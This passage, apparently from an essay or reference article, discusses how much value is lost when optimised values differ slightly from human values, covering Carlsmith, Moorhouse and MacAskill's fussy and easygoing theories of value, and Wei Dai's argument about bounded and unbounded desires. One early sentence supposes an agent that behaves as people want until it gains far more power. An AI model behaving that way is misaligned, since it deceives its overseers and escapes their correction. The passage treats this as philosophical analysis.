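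Extreme optimisation matters most when two sets of values are similar. Someone who wants to maximise total happiness and someone who wants to maximise average happiness will usually agree about curing a disease, but they disagree sharply when one of them can create any population. Similarly, an agent with a slightly odd idea of honesty and helpfulness might behave much as people want until it gained far more power. By contrast, human beings and a paperclip maker want such different things that even a paperclip maker that optimised only weakly would produce little that people value.

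Some pairs of values are not fragile under any amount of optimization. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be content in a universe that another agent has filled with them, though the second agent would be very disappointed with only one. A person who cares mainly about preventing suffering would have little to fear from a universe full of paperclips, because paperclips do not suffer. Carlsmith adds that an agent could give some weight to what others want. If modest resources would satisfy those others, a little weight might be enough to give them most of what they want.

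Many people feel safer if power is divided among several agents, but Carlsmith is unsure why that would help someone whose values none of the agents share. If makers of paperclips, staples and drawing pins divided up the universe, no part of it would contain much that humans would want. One reply is that powerful groups in human societies usually leave some freedom and property even to individuals whose aims they do not share. That restraint depends on laws and moral norms, which these makers might not have.

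Carlsmith also applies the argument from extreme optimisation to human beings. As he states it, the argument holds however small the difference between two sets of values. Two hedonists with slightly different definitions of the best pleasure would regard each other's ideal universes as nearly worthless. Someone who took this seriously enough would trust nobody else with great power, and would not trust themselves after reading a book that changed their mind. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than paperclips. If he is right, either human values converge on reflection or slightly wrong values can still lead to good outcomes under heavy optimisation. In the second case, a good approximation would be much more useful.

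### How narrow the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), two researchers at Forethought, try to work out which accounts of value make the best futures hard to reach. They define a best feasible future as one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, better than in 9,999 of 10,000 possible outcomes. They give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the two. They call any future above 0.5 "mostly great" and any future above 0.9 a eutopia.

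Their standard is stricter than it sounds. They describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live as they please in peace, with hardly any suffering among other animals. These people might still own conscious computer programs, or be wrong about what makes a life go well. Those who care about the total amount of happiness could also object that the society is far too small.

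To show how a single flaw might matter so much, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures fit five factors. The table compares their product with their average.

| How the five factors combine | Average future | Best 1 in 1,000 | Share of futures at least half as good as that |
|---|---|---|---|
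| Product | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

Hardly any futures are mostly great if the factors are multiplied, but most are if they are averaged. The model illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, because the choice to multiply determines the result. It also assumes the factors are independent, but a society that is wise about one moral question may well be wise about others.

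Their more systematic argument doesn't depend on this model. They examine how value grows with the resources a civilisation controls, and sort theories into "fussy" ones, on which few likely futures are mostly great, and "easygoing" ones, on which many are.

| Account of value | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Fussy | A mostly great future must use most reachable resources, and use them extremely well |
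| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Fussy | Humanity's share is too small for the limit to make a practical difference |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, with separate totals for good and bad | Fussy | A tiny proportion of bad things can cancel much of the good |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, after subtracting bad from good | Easygoing | A large amount of good can make up for bad things and waste |

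About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on the first account a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Resources alone would not be enough either if the best ways of using them are far better than the rest, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is likely. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

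The third account is fussy for a different reason. Suppose that one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the limit, and that bad things count as heavily as good ones. A civilisation spread across every reachable star could almost reach the limit for good things. But if one solar system's worth of it were terrible, that would subtract half the limit, leaving a total of at most half the limit. With roughly 100 billion stars per galaxy, that is about one star in 2 × 10²¹.

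Under the easygoing account, if a million galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, the future's total value would be zero, as bad as extinction. Adding one happy solar system would then make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this odd result as a reason to doubt the account, and conclude that most plausible theories are fussy.

Fussy theories have uncomfortable consequences too. On the first account, a gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would reject the theory rather than take that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that it can look fanatical. They also leave out theories on which some futures cannot be compared at all, which many pluralists would accept.

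Their conclusion is much weaker than Yudkowsky's, because a future could achieve a tiny fraction of the value that was possible and still be wonderful for everyone in it. An approximate description of human values might lead to such a future. This would count as losing nearly everything when compared with the best feasible future, but not when compared with the world today.

A narrow target may be easy to hit if someone aims at it. The companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), uses flight as an example. Very few arrangements of metal will fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection produced wings several times, although only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for them. People might similarly reach a near-best future if enough of them came to want it and understood what it required, or if those who did could bargain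 with everyone else.

Current agreement that health and wealth are valuable is weak evidence that people's values would converge, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. People who agree about curing diseases may disagree about what to do with their healthy lives afterwards. Forethought nevertheless reports that arguments for convergence changed MacAskill's mind. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10. These are one philosopher's estimates, but they suggest that reaching a narrow target is not necessarily hopeless.

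### Complicated values and simple futures

Wei Dai argued in 2010 that complicated values might not require a complicated future. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human being and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but experience pleasure. As long as the alien cannot do this, it behaves much like a human, looking after its friends and enjoying music. But if it passed its values on to a sufficiently powerful AI, the AI would fill the universe with that matter, even though the alien's values are at least as complicated as ours.

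Human beings may be a little like the alien. Most of what people want, such as good food and close friends, takes only so much to satisfy. A few desires might keep growing with the resources available. Suppose that all the limited desires together can contribute at most 1,000 units of value, and that one unlimited desire contributes a unit for every star. With $n$ stars, the total is

$$V = 1{,}000 + n.$$

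The limited desires matter a thousand times as much as the unlimited one for somebody with one star, but they make up only about one part in a hundred million of what matters for a civilisation with the 100 billion stars of a large galaxy. An AI with a description of only the unlimited desire could therefore get almost everything that mattered by this measure, even if the full list of limited desires ran to thousands of pages.

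Wei Dai pointed out that this works only if the values are added together. If the limited desires multiply the unlimited one, leaving them out could make the whole future worthless. For example, a billion stars' worth of discoveries might have no value if nobody cared about anyone else. People may also value variety across the whole future, in which case no single arrangement would be worth copying everywhere.

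He did not claim to know whether human values work like the alien's, and he worried that people might use the idea to excuse a single grand moral principle. He suggested comparing what a short description leaves out with the risk of making a mistake in a long one. If the short description were certain to lose 1 per cent of the value, and an attempt to copy everything had a 5 per cent chance of losing it all, the short description would be the better choice, because its expected value would be 99 per cent of the total, compared with 95 per cent for the full copy.
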